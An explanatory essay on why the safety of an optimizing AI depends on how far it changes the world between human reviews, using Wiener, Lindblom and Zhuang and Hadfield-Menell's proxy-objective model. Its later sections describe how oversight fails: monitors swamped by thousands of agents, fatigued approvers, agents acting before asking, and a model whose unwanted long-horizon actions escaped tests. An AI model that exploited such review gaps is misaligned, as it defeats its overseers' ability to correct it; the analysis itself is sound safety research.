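# Measuring the Step Size of Optimization by Feedback Latency Instead of Change per Action

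## The claim and the argument it answers

Optimization means searching for actions that raise some score. One measure of an optimizing system's step size is the change per action, which is how far one action moves the state of the world. Another is the effective step size, which is how far the world moves before a correction can take effect. The two are about equal for a person rearranging a room, because she checks the result after every move, but they can differ by a factor of a thousand for software that acts a thousand times between human checks.

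The claim is that safety depends on the effective step size. If so, a fast system may be taking large steps even when each action is tiny, so tiny actions alone don't make it safe. The claim responds to a common argument for optimism about AI, which holds that an incomplete goal need not end in disaster because people can improve the world a little at a time and correct mistakes as they go.

### What a stated goal leaves out

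People hardly ever write down everything they want. In *The science of "muddling" through*, a classic paper on public administration, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official responsible for inflation policy. The official could list every value it affects, such as full employment, reasonable business profits and the protection of small savings, and then compare all possible policies against the whole list. Or he could set a simple goal of keeping prices level, perhaps with a few other goals, and disregard most of the remaining values. Keeping prices level is then a proxy objective, which is a stated goal that covers only part of what people care about. If he disregards the protection of small savings, it becomes an omitted attribute, which is something people care about that the proxy objective leaves out.

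Omissions do little harm while nobody pushes very hard. The trouble comes with strong optimization. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considered a system that optimizes over n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables they may dislike the result very much. The mechanism is a matter of trade-offs. Time, money and material that now support an omitted attribute can often buy a little more of the proxy. Nothing in the objective counts the loss, so the exchange looks worthwhile at any price and goes on until there is nothing left to exchange. (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later built a mathematical model of this.)

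The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once they make it a target. Often the real value rises with the measure for a while, then falls as the measure keeps rising.

A school timetable can show both halves of the pattern. Suppose a school divides 30 hours a week between tested subjects (x hours) and everything else (y hours), and the real worth of the week is √x + √y, so that extra hours of either kind help less and less. The proxy objective is the test score, which depends on √x alone. The school starts with 5 tested hours and 25 others. Each hour it moves into tested subjects raises the score, and at first also raises the real worth, from 7.24 to 7.75 at an even split. Beyond 15 tested hours, the score keeps rising but the real worth falls. A school that optimized only test scores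 would end with 30 tested hours and no others, where the real worth is 5.48, well below the initial 7.24.

*Don't over-optimize things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another example. Bob is trying to minimize the travel time of Alice's journey from one city to another. His first ideas, a taxi or the train, are good. As he keeps trying to save time, he proposes a private jet that uses the street outside as a runway, and a skydiving instructor who jumps with Alice onto the hotel roof. Bob only partly understands the purpose of the trip, so his plans get worse as he puts in more effort. His first ideas were good because he chose where to start looking using a lot of knowledge he never stated.

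*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), notes that Russell's statement about extreme values is likely true of a system that pushes some variable unusually high or low. The statement might not hold for a system that only has to bring its variables to plausible values. But many everyday proxies, such as revenue or test scores, are things people want more of.

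### The argument from small steps

Now suppose the head of the school moves one hour a term and looks at the pupils after each change. The first harmful move, from 15 tested hours to 16, loses about 0.004 out of 7.75. She might well miss a loss that small, but the next ones are larger and she has a whole term to think about each. Once she notices, she moves an hour or two back, and the incomplete goal has done almost no damage. If she had waited, the damage would have grown quickly. The last move, from 29 hours to 30, loses 0.91, about two hundred times the first loss.

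Lindblom made this argument for government. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), that a wise policy-maker expects his policies to achieve only part of what he hopes and to have effects he would rather have avoided. By proceeding through "a succession of incremental changes", this policy-maker "avoids serious lasting mistakes", in part because past steps have taught him what similar steps will probably do. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, notes on Lindblom's paper, lists the neglect of important affected values among the method's features. It advises people who use the method to keep future options open and to build "points for review and change" into a program. On this account, small steps are useful because they leave little to correct at each review, so they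 would offer no protection without the reviews.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has applied the argument to AI. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he discusses the worry that an AI given an incomplete goal, such as maintaining the water level behind a dam, might flood a town. He thinks such stories are self-refuting, since they need people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing how it works. In his view AI is like any other technology. Engineers develop it incrementally, test it before use, and keep adjusting it for efficacy and safety. (His remarks on the narrow abilities of AI have dated badly, but this argument does not depend on them.) *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* extends the point to whole societies. Laws, norms, media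 and institutions carry information about problems back to decision-makers, and a society with good channels of this kind can adapt them as circumstances change and so domesticate its technology.

AI companies describe their own work in similar terms. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI prefers "taking incremental steps, while measuring and testing continuously" to working backward from hypothetical end states. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. OpenAI cites the episode as support for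 iterative deployment, the gradual release of systems to learn from their use. It is a fair example of looking and correcting, although the account is the company's own and the unwanted actions came before the pause.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has criticized the earlier of these posts. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks it tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, frequent checks may not help much, because corrections that must wait for overwhelming proof come late.

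Other optimists hope that the AI's goal will be nearly right from the start. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that human values already span a range, so an AI whose values differ slightly from them may do no great harm, and that a system that learns values from examples may come close. That argument concerns the distance between two goals, whereas the argument from small steps concerns how much the world changes before someone intervenes. Her comparison with corporations is closer to the argument from small steps. Corporations are powerful, pursue goals that plainly differ from human goals, and cause problems, yet other people and organized groups mostly keep those problems under control. Grace mentions one possible explanation, which is that corporations consist of humans, so other humans can somewhat control them. Speed may also be part of the explanation,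 since a company that works through its staff does not act a thousand times faster than a regulator.

### The reply

One can accept nearly all of this and still ask what makes a step small. Correction needs a feedback opportunity, which is a moment at which someone able to correct the system sees the state of the world and can stop or redirect the system. The reply then has four premises:

1. Small steps are safe because correction comes between them.
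2. Correction comes at feedback opportunities, not after every action.
3. So the step that matters is the change between one feedback opportunity and the next.
4. A fast system can make that change large with tiny actions.

If the premises hold, tiny actions do not by themselves make an incomplete goal safe.

For example, suppose a system raises some quantity by 0.01% every second, with each increase compounding on the last. Few people would notice any single change. But the quantity is up by 0.6% after a minute and 43% after an hour, and after three hours, or 10,800 seconds, it has nearly tripled (1.0001^10,800 ≈ 2.9). The same behavior therefore looks like a series of small steps to a reviewer who checks every minute and like one large step to a reviewer who checks every three hours.

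Optimists can hardly dispute that correction makes small steps safe, since that is why they trust small steps. But correction works only if the reviewer recognizes the mistake and people can still undo it. The other premises are easier to dispute. Designers might make review as fast as action, perhaps by giving the job to other machines. And a number that grows freely on paper may be a poor guide to changes in factories, laws or habits. Pinker stresses that an intelligent system has to learn about the world through a cycle that depends on "the pace at which events unfold in the physical world". Later sections test each premise.

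### Wiener's version of 1960

The core of the reply comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He granted that people can in principle eventually understand everything a machine does, but argued that they may not understand it in less time than the machine takes to do it. Their criticism of the machine therefore "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". For example, by the time a driver reacts to what he sees and stops his car, it may already have run into a wall.

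An off switch is not enough, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared two medical conditions, paralysis and ataxia. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he does not sense the position of his body. Similarly, people in charge of a machine that processes data faster than they can follow are able to stop it but lack the information to know when they should. Even someone who sees the trouble may need time to find the remedy. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the broom keeps carrying water until the boy nearly drowns, and the master returns just in time. If the boy had needed to search his master's books for the right charm, he might have drowned before he found it.

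The paper's simplest example involves no intelligent machine. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and the owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Productivity is the proxy objective, and demand for the bottles is the omitted attribute. One more bottle does no noticeable harm, and inspecting every bottle for cracks would not have helped, because the owner lacked information about the market.

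Wiener traced the danger to man and machine operating on two time scales. He added that the same sort of trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. So the bottle factory can be dangerous even if it is slow in absolute terms, as long as it acts faster than information reaches its owner.

He therefore warned that if a machine's action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire. Irrevocability matters because people can correct even a fast change late if it is easy to undo. They can live with an incomplete purpose while they can still interrupt or undo what the machine does, and Lindblom's policy-maker and Pinker's engineers assume that they can.

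Wiener gave illustrations but no measurements of delay. His best evidence from working machines was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and learning. It shows that a machine can escape its maker's full control within about a day, but not that it will do harm before anyone reacts.

Pinker's essay is partly a response to Wiener's book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, not to his 1960 paper. Pinker sees a tension between Wiener's faith in self-correcting open societies and his dread of runaway technology. The two views fit together well enough once we account for delay, because a society can have excellent feedback channels and still receive the feedback six months late. Pinker himself acknowledges that "miscalibrated negative feedback" can cause social lurches and oscillations.

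## What counts as one step

Wiener's driver, who hits a wall before he can react, helps define the measure exactly. Suppose his car travels at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). Its engine fires 80 times a second, and each firing moves the car forward 25 cm. The driver is reading a map and glances at the road once a second. If he sees something wrong, the car responds to his correction 1.5 seconds after that glance. These figures are invented, but a real car could match them.

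| Quantity | Meaning | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Change per action (a) | How far one action moves the state of the world | 0.25 m per firing |
| Rate of change (ε) | The most the state of the world moves per unit of time, all actions taken together | 20 m/s |
| Review interval (δ) | The time between one feedback opportunity and the next | 1 s between glances |
| Feedback latency (τ) | The time from an observation of the state until a correction based on it takes effect | 1.5 s |
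| Effective step size | How far the world moves before a correction can take effect, at most ε(δ + τ) | At most 50 m |

The last row follows from the others. Suppose the driver nudges the steering wheel by accident just after a glance. She sees the result at her next glance, δ later, and her correction takes effect τ after that, so the car is on the wrong course for up to δ + τ. Its speed is at most ε, so it travels at most ε(δ + τ) = 20 × 2.5 = 50 m in that time. In general, if s(t) is the state of the world at time t, the distance from s(t) to s(t + δ + τ) is at most the rate of change added up over that period, which is at most ε(δ + τ).

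The engine fires 200 times in those 50 m, so the effective step size is 200 times the change per action. If the driver could look after each firing and correct the car instantly, δ would be 1/80 of a second, τ would be zero, and the effective step size would be 25 cm, the same as the change per action.

The bound describes the worst case. If the nudge comes at a random moment between glances, she waits δ/2 on average for her next glance, and the car goes 40 m. Looking more often shortens this distance, but even if she never took her eyes off the road, the car would travel ετ = 30 m before it responded.

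The symbols ε and δ come from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In that paper's model, a person looks at the world at regular intervals and can, at the same moment, give the machine a new objective or switch it off. The model therefore has no separate term for latency, and the τ in the bound is an addition.

Latency also adds nothing if the system stops and waits for the reviewer. A learner driver who stops at every junction to ask the instructor for directions covers no distance while the instructor thinks. Many AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a series of actions, work roughly like this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If such a system then waits for an answer, it changes the world by at most 10a between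 reviews. This limit is less reassuring when the steps involve sending money than when they involve reading files.

But waiting slows work down considerably. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sessions with its Claude model spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without those waits, the same work would take a fifth of the time, so companies have a strong reason to let agents continue without stopping for it.

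### Where the latency comes from

Only 20 of the car's 50 m come from the gap between glances. The other 30 m come from 1.5 seconds of latency. After the nudge, the car starts to drift towards the edge of the road. Suppose the drift is still too slight to see at the driver's next glance and takes another 0.4 seconds to appear. She then needs 0.3 seconds to notice it, 0.3 seconds to understand that the off-center wheel is causing it, not the wind, and 0.2 seconds to decide to steer instead of braking. Her hands and the tires need the last 0.3 seconds to turn the car.

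Latency is counted from the first check after a small change, even if that check shows nothing wrong. If the count began only when harm became visible, a harm that took a year to appear would seem to have a short latency because people reacted quickly once they saw it.

The correction may also be gradual. If the driver brakes at 7 meters per second squared, the car needs another 2.9 seconds and 29 m to stop after the brakes engage. Counting this time at full speed would overstate the distance, but leaving it out would understate the distance, and the car would hit Wiener's wall. A late correction can also be wrong, because it responds to a state that has already passed.

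Feedback latency can come mostly from noticing a fault or mostly from fixing it, depending on the setting. Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice noticed the flood at once but did not know how to stop it. People who supervise software often fail to notice the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. Even if the participants could have fixed such a defect quickly, the latency lasts until someone finds it another way.

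The phrase "human in the loop" gives little idea of the feedback latency because it covers several different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity, inspecting the finished product and investigating an incident. Each job comes with different information and a different latency. Someone who confirms a payment can stop it before any money moves, whereas an investigator may start work weeks after the incident.

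Latency also depends on what has gone wrong. The driver corrects a drift within a couple of seconds, but she may not notice a slow tire leak for months. So one system can have several effective step sizes, one for each thing people care about. The step size will often be largest for the omitted attributes, since people rarely measure something they forgot to mention.

### Directed and random change

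The bound assumes that every action pushes in the same direction. Suppose gusts of wind each shift the car sideways by 1 cm. If 100 gusts all come from the left, they shift the car by 1 m, enough to carry it over the line in an ordinary lane. If each gust is equally likely to come from either side, the typical shift after 100 gusts is only about 10 cm.

A sequence of n actions of size a covers a path of length na. If the actions all point in the same direction, the net displacement (the straight-line distance from start to finish) is also na. If their directions are random and independent, it is typically about a√n. This is because the squared displacement is the sum of one a² term for each action and one cross term for each pair of actions. A cross term is positive when the two actions point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones, so with random directions the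 cross terms average to zero. The average squared displacement is therefore na², and its square root is a√n.

The drift from even a slight bias eventually exceeds the random scatter. If 55% of the gusts come from the left and 45% from the right, the average push is a tenth of a gust to the right. After 100 gusts the drift is 10 cm, about as much as the scatter. After 10,000 gusts the drift is 10 m and the scatter only about 1 m.

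An optimizer is far more biased than this wind, because it chooses every action by the same score. In the school timetable, every change moved an hour towards the tested subjects. A real optimizer's path may bend around obstacles, so its net displacement will usually fall somewhat short of na, but it still grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Making a directed process four times as fast therefore roughly quadruples its displacement over a given time, whereas the same speedup only doubles the typical displacement of a random process.

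### Distance and scale

So far the state of the world has been a car's position, and we have measured changes to it in meters. Even for a car, a meter sideways can matter much more than a meter forward. For a company or a city, someone has to decide how to compare a change in profits with a change in air quality, and the effective step size depends on that decision.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this difficulty by assuming that distance is measured across every attribute people care about, including those the objective leaves out. In practice nobody has the full list. If people measure only the quantities in the proxy objective, the system may seem to change nothing while it ruins something the objective omits. They could instead use a crude measure of total change, such as the number of files altered or the amount of money moved. This would capture changes in more of the omitted attributes,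 but it would also count a great deal of harmless change.

Whether a step is large or small also depends on the size of the region in which the last feedback still holds. If a driver on an empty motorway can see 300 m ahead, a 50 m step covers a sixth of the road she has just checked. On a street where parked cars hide everything beyond 10 m, the same step is too long, because it covers five times the distance she can see.

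Drivers seem to judge steps in this way. *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited* (Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of 97 drivers in a simulator whose screens stayed dark until the driver pressed a paddle, which showed the road for half a second. The drivers chose their own speed, and those who drove most accurately with the least looking would get a cinema ticket.

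| Setting | Average distance driven blind | Average time driven blind |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 3.8 m | 0.67 s |
| Suburban roads | 9.9 m | 0.95 s |
| Highways | 15.5 m | 0.74 s |

On highways, the drivers spent less time without seeing the road than they did on suburban roads, but they covered more distance in that time because they were driving about twice as fast. Kujala and colleagues explain the distances by event density, the number of relevant events per meter of road. In their model, a driver looks up when her uncertainty reaches the most she will tolerate, so the distance she drives without looking equals that tolerance divided by the event density. A highway has few relevant events per meter, so a glance stays useful over a longer distance.

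They also reworked data that Senders and colleagues had collected in 1967 by intermittently covering a driver's view on an interstate road. One driver traveled about 30 m between looks regardless of speed. In the terms used here, this driver held εδ constant, looking every 1.5 seconds at 20 m/s and every second at 30 m/s.

These distances show what felt comfortable, which may differ from what was safe. Individual drivers strayed over a lane marking anywhere from 2 to 120 times. On the same highways, some drivers were also willing to drive blind about three times as far as others, so an overseer's own sense of a small step is a rough guide at best.

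For a system with a proxy objective, the region that matters is the improvement neighbourhood, the area around the current state in which gains on the proxy are also real gains. Its size depends on where the system starts. In the school timetable, moving five hours into tested subjects raises the real worth of the week by 0.40 if the school starts with 5 tested hours, but lowers it by 0.11 if the school starts with 15.

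### How the measure differs from related ideas

Effective step size depends on speed, the review interval, and the latency together. If a van is moving at 5 m/s and its driver reads a message for 20 seconds, it can travel 108 m before he corrects its course, assuming the same 1.5 seconds of latency. That is more than twice as far as the faster car.

Acting continuously is no protection either. If we replace the car's engine with an electric motor, which pushes smoothly rather than in separate firings, the change per action shrinks to zero, but the car still travels 50 m before it responds. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also moves along a continuous path, yet they conclude that it must not change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react. The change per action depends partly on how we count actions, so counting one action as a thousand makes it a thousand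 times smaller but leaves the effective step size the same.

The effective step size measures how much happens before a correction, but the danger also depends on how much the correction can restore. A wrong turn may take the driver 10 km out of her way, but she can drive back. If she hits a cyclist, the last half meter may do harm that nobody can repair.

AI researchers often compare systems by the length of task they can complete, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need. Task length is separate from how long a system runs between checks. An agent that can do a week's work may stop for approval after every action, and a simple program may run unchecked for months, as Wiener's bottle factory did. In practice, task length and the time between checks are likely to grow together, because people want capable agents to work alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that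 close oversight can undermine the core value of such agents, their ability to operate autonomously.

### Hard cases

Whether movements cancel out depends on which attributes the distance includes. If a car goes round a roundabout ten times and leaves by the road it came in on, its net change in position is zero, but the fuel used on all ten circuits counts because later circuits don't put any back. Cancellation also depends on when someone looks. A car can swerve into the oncoming lane and return between two glances, and its position at the second glance gives no hint of the danger. The effective step size should therefore cover the farthest point the system reaches before a correction, even if it comes back. The bound ε(δ + τ) already allows for this, because no point on the way can lie farther off than the bound.

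Next, suppose the driver takes the car onto a ferry. She has checked the destination and approved the trip, but once the ramp closes she will travel 40 km with no chance to change her mind. The effective step size is 40 km, despite her approval. Her approval can still enlarge the region in which her feedback holds. She knows where the ferry goes, so the timetable is a good guide to the whole crossing. Approving an unfamiliar plan in advance gives much less protection, because the approval is only as reliable as the forecast behind it.

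A slow leak raises the opposite problem, a change too gradual to see. Suppose a tire starts at 2.4 bar and loses 0.02 bar a week. The driver checks it by eye every morning, but it looks normal for 30 weeks, by which time it has lost a quarter of its pressure. The driver reviews the tire's appearance daily, but the feedback latency for its pressure is at least 30 weeks, so the effective step is large even though the pressure changes slowly. A pressure gauge would help, but looking more often would not. Some harms can't be detected with any available gauge, and the measure gives no useful limit for those.

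Many copies of a system can together cause fast change even if each acts slowly. If one remote supervisor oversees a thousand self-driving cars and checks a different one each second, a fault in a single car may go unseen for 1,000 seconds. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 km in that time. If all the cars share a fault, such as a preference for the same narrow street, she may find it in the first car she checks, but by then a thousand cars are heading for that street. The number of copies therefore multiplies the review interval for an isolated fault and the rate of change for a shared one. It multiplies both if she has to correct a shared fault one car at a time. If the copies made independent random changes, these would partly cancel, and their combined effect would be about √1,000 ≈ 32 times that of one copy. But copies of one system with one objective will tend to make changes in the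 same direction.

This case is no longer hypothetical. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and notes that it can begin long before any specific failure goes undetected. Although the monitors provide some review of their own, the figures show that the review interval is much longer for people than for monitors. They do not measure how much the agents' combined work affects anything people care about.

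Finally, a review counts as a feedback opportunity only if the reviewer has the power to stop the system. A back-seat passenger may see the road as well as a driving instructor does, but only the instructor has a brake pedal. *Regulating AI Agents* sets a similar standard for meaningful oversight, which requires people to monitor agents in real time and, where necessary, override them. If an agent asks for permission after it has already done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

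A reviewer who can stop the system but seldom does is harder to classify. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight. Agents produce actions and text faster than people can meaningfully review them, and users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention to them. We can include such lapses in the measure by estimating how often a review catches a visible fault. If each review independently has a one in ten chance of catching it, detection takes ten reviews on average, so the system behaves as if its review interval were ten times longer. This may underestimate the delay, because a tired reviewer who has missed a fault once is likely to miss it again.

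## A model in which speed and review interval decide the outcome

The reviewer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has nearly ideal conditions for correcting mistakes. She never gets tired, sees everything she cares about, understands it at once, and can switch the machine off at any review. Even so, she can guarantee improvement only if the machine moves slowly enough relative to the interval between reviews.

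### A world with a budget

The model has a human and a robot, which stand for any designer and any AI system. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the human cares about. Her utility U(s) measures how good she finds the state, and it rises whenever any attribute rises.

A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible, and C also rises with every attribute. Once the robot reaches C(s) = 0, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

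The human can change the world only through the robot, and she can't describe all her wishes to it. Her proxy objective mentions J attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world continuously. A rate function f(t) gives the speed and direction of the change at each moment, and the state at time t is the initial state plus all the change since then:

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du

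The human knows that the robot will keep raising the proxy and will eventually get it as high as it can go. She knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility, U, is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers' proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. When the robot optimizes this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the proxy covers any other pair of attributes.

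### When a fixed proxy ends badly

Theorem 2 of the paper gives the conditions under which a proxy that the human sets and never revisits must lead to a bad outcome. For any level of utility u, however low, consider the set of possible states worth at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without the state becoming either impossible or worth less than u. Then every fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings the human's utility to u or below, as long as the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can increase to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

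The proof of the main direction starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all possible states worth at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy gives another possible state with a higher proxy score. This new state must be worth less than u, because no possible state worth at least u scores higher than the first. If a robot pushes the proxy score to its limit, the score eventually stays above the first state's, and every state the robot reaches from then on is worth less than u.

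The compactness condition usually comes from diminishing returns or worsening tradeoffs. Suppose neither is present, with U = s₁ + s₂ and a budget of s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10. A robot that optimizes only s₁ can then trade away s₂ forever, one for one, and the human loses nothing. If each further unit of s₁ is worth less to her or requires giving up more s₂, further trades eventually make her worse off.

The theorem does not depend on the size of the robot's actions. The robot's path is already continuous, so it changes the world by an infinitesimal amount at each moment, yet it can still end up in an arbitrarily bad state. Slowing the robot down would not help either, because it would follow the same path and nobody would be watching during the extra time.

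The theorem assumes that the robot pushes the proxy to its limit. A comment accompanying the paper's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, argues that maximizing expected utility in the real world is a poor model of what AI systems do by default. A system that settles for a good enough score may stop before the harm arrives, but it may also stop too late, and no one could tell which from the proxy alone.

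Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the theorem as showing that optimizing an incomplete proxy can in some cases be arbitrarily bad, given certain assumptions. Their experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner. In each world, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in more and more of the other to make a series of proxies. They then calculated what an agent would do as it optimized each proxy harder. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

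The proxies behind that figure were random mixtures, not lists with something missing, so it doesn't estimate how often Theorem 2 applies. It does suggest the theorem's conditions matter, since a proxy that is merely wrong often does no such damage. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping the optimization before the fall begins, so nobody has to watch for it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic about fixed objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they say it is unclear whether the disasters in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, would be easy to avoid. In their model, an agent knows its environment well and chooses the plan that scores best on a fixed objective about outcomes. Under their conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make such an objective safe. An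 agent that knows nothing about its environment does little harm, much as a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and stays down.

Marklund and colleagues therefore propose limiting the agent's capability while keeping its objective fixed, and they prove that the right limit leads to valuable outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy leaves the robot's capability unchanged and lets the human change the objective along the way.

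### Adding a reviewer

In the interactive version of the model, the human looks once every δ and sees the current state and the full history. She can then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off, and the robot follows her latest choice until she looks again.

Proposition 3 considers the worst the robot could do between the human's reviews. The robot could raise ad revenue slightly while destroying content diversity very quickly, and this would still count as progress on the proxy. If the human wants to be safe against every possible robot, her best choice is to switch it off immediately, which gains her nothing.

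A speed limit makes this worst case less severe but doesn't remove it. If community well-being starts at 8 and the robot can move 3.6 units between reviews, the robot can reduce well-being to about 4.4 while barely raising revenue. The human still gets the best guaranteed outcome by switching the robot off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, which roughly means that it wastes nothing. It may still sacrifice diversity, but only to get more of what the proxy rewards. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, revises the definition to compare only the changes in the omitted attributes. The robot is then inefficient if it could have reached the same proxy score while changing those attributes less, even if that meant changing the attributes in the proxy more.

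With an efficient robot, the human can do well by choosing the proxy carefully. The paper defines the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility she would gain from a little more of it, per unit of budget used. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, the robot has to take the budget for them from attributes with lower sensitivities. At first, each unit of budget it moves therefore gains her more utility than it loses her.

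Theorem 3 applies when the J attributes in the proxy are strictly more sensitive than all the others, and the proxy scores each state as U would if the omitted attributes stayed at their current values. There is then a neighbourhood around the current state, called the improvement neighbourhood, in which any state that an efficient robot can reach and that has a higher proxy score also has higher utility. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this may be part of why optimization tends to work out well in the short term. People write objectives that represent their wishes fairly well in circumstances close to the present ones.

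Proposition 4 assumes that the robot's rate of change is always below ε, so the robot can't get farther than εδ from its current state before the human looks again. If a ball of radius εδ around that state fits inside the improvement neighbourhood, the world must be better at her next look than it is now. She can then choose a new proxy for the new state and repeat the process. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain that the robot must not alter things "too quickly relative to the time that humans take to react to it".

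Hadfield-Menell put the idea less formally in Imbue's interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021). A proxy that poorly describes what people want in the long run can still provide "local directions of improvement" if they can update it "fast enough".

The condition in Proposition 4 contains the rate of change and the review interval but not the change per action. It is a sufficient condition, so a robot that doesn't meet it may still do good, but the human has no guarantee that it will.

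### A worked example

This example uses the paper's utility function and budget for the recommender, but the starting state and the speeds are invented. Well-being starts at 8, diversity at 4, engagement quality at 4 and ad revenue at 2. Their squares, 64 + 16 + 16 + 4, add up to the full budget of 100, and U = 18. The proxy is ad revenue alone.

Revenue is a good choice of proxy here. All four attributes count equally towards U, but raising a low one uses less of the budget. Raising revenue from 2 to 3 uses 9 − 4 = 5 units, while lowering well-being from 8 to 7 frees 64 − 49 = 15. An attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for diversity and engagement, and 0.0625 for well-being.

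Suppose the robot pays for revenue out of well-being. Diversity and engagement stay at 4, so the squares of the other two must add up to 68, and the robot moves along a circle of radius √68 ≈ 8.25. If θ is the robot's angle on this circle, then

U = 8 + √68 (cos θ + sin θ)

The robot starts at θ = 0.245 radians. U peaks at θ = π/4 ≈ 0.785, where well-being and revenue are both 5.83 and U is 19.66. The path to this point is √68 × (0.785 − 0.245) ≈ 4.46 long. Beyond it, U falls because the loss in well-being outweighs the gain in revenue. U is back at 18 when the path from the start reaches 8.91, where revenue is 8 and well-being is 2.

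Now compare two robots that take this path while the human looks once an hour.

| | Slower robot | Faster robot |
|---|---|---|
| Change per action (a) | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Actions per second | 1 | 10 |
| Rate of change (ε) | 0.001 per second | 0.003 per second |
| Distance moved in an hour (εδ) | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Well-being after an hour | 6.40 | 0.13 |
| Ad revenue after an hour | 5.20 | 8.25 |
| U after an hour | 19.6 | 16.4 |

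The faster robot's actions are less than a third the size of the slower robot's, but it takes ten times as many and so travels three times as far. The slower robot stops short of the peak and leaves the human better off, while the faster one goes so far past the peak that it erases all the gains and nearly wipes out the human's well-being.

The human can see this at her next review, and she correctly makes well-being the new proxy, since it is now by far the most sensitive attribute. If the robot raises well-being by giving up revenue, it moves 10.8 back along the same circle and after another hour is back where it started, with U = 18. Revenue is then the most sensitive attribute again. This cycle could repeat forever, with utility swinging between 18 and 16.4 even though she makes the right choice every hour.

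The slower robot's good result was also luck, because the proxy doesn't specify where the budget for revenue should come from. An efficient robot might take it from diversity instead. Diversity starts at 4, much closer to revenue's 2, so there is less to gain from the trade. U peaks at 18.32 after a path of only 1.44 and is back at 18 after 2.88. After an hour, the slower robot has moved 3.6 and U is 17.6. So even the slower robot can do harm with hourly review, and the human can't rule this out in advance because she doesn't know which attribute the robot will draw on.

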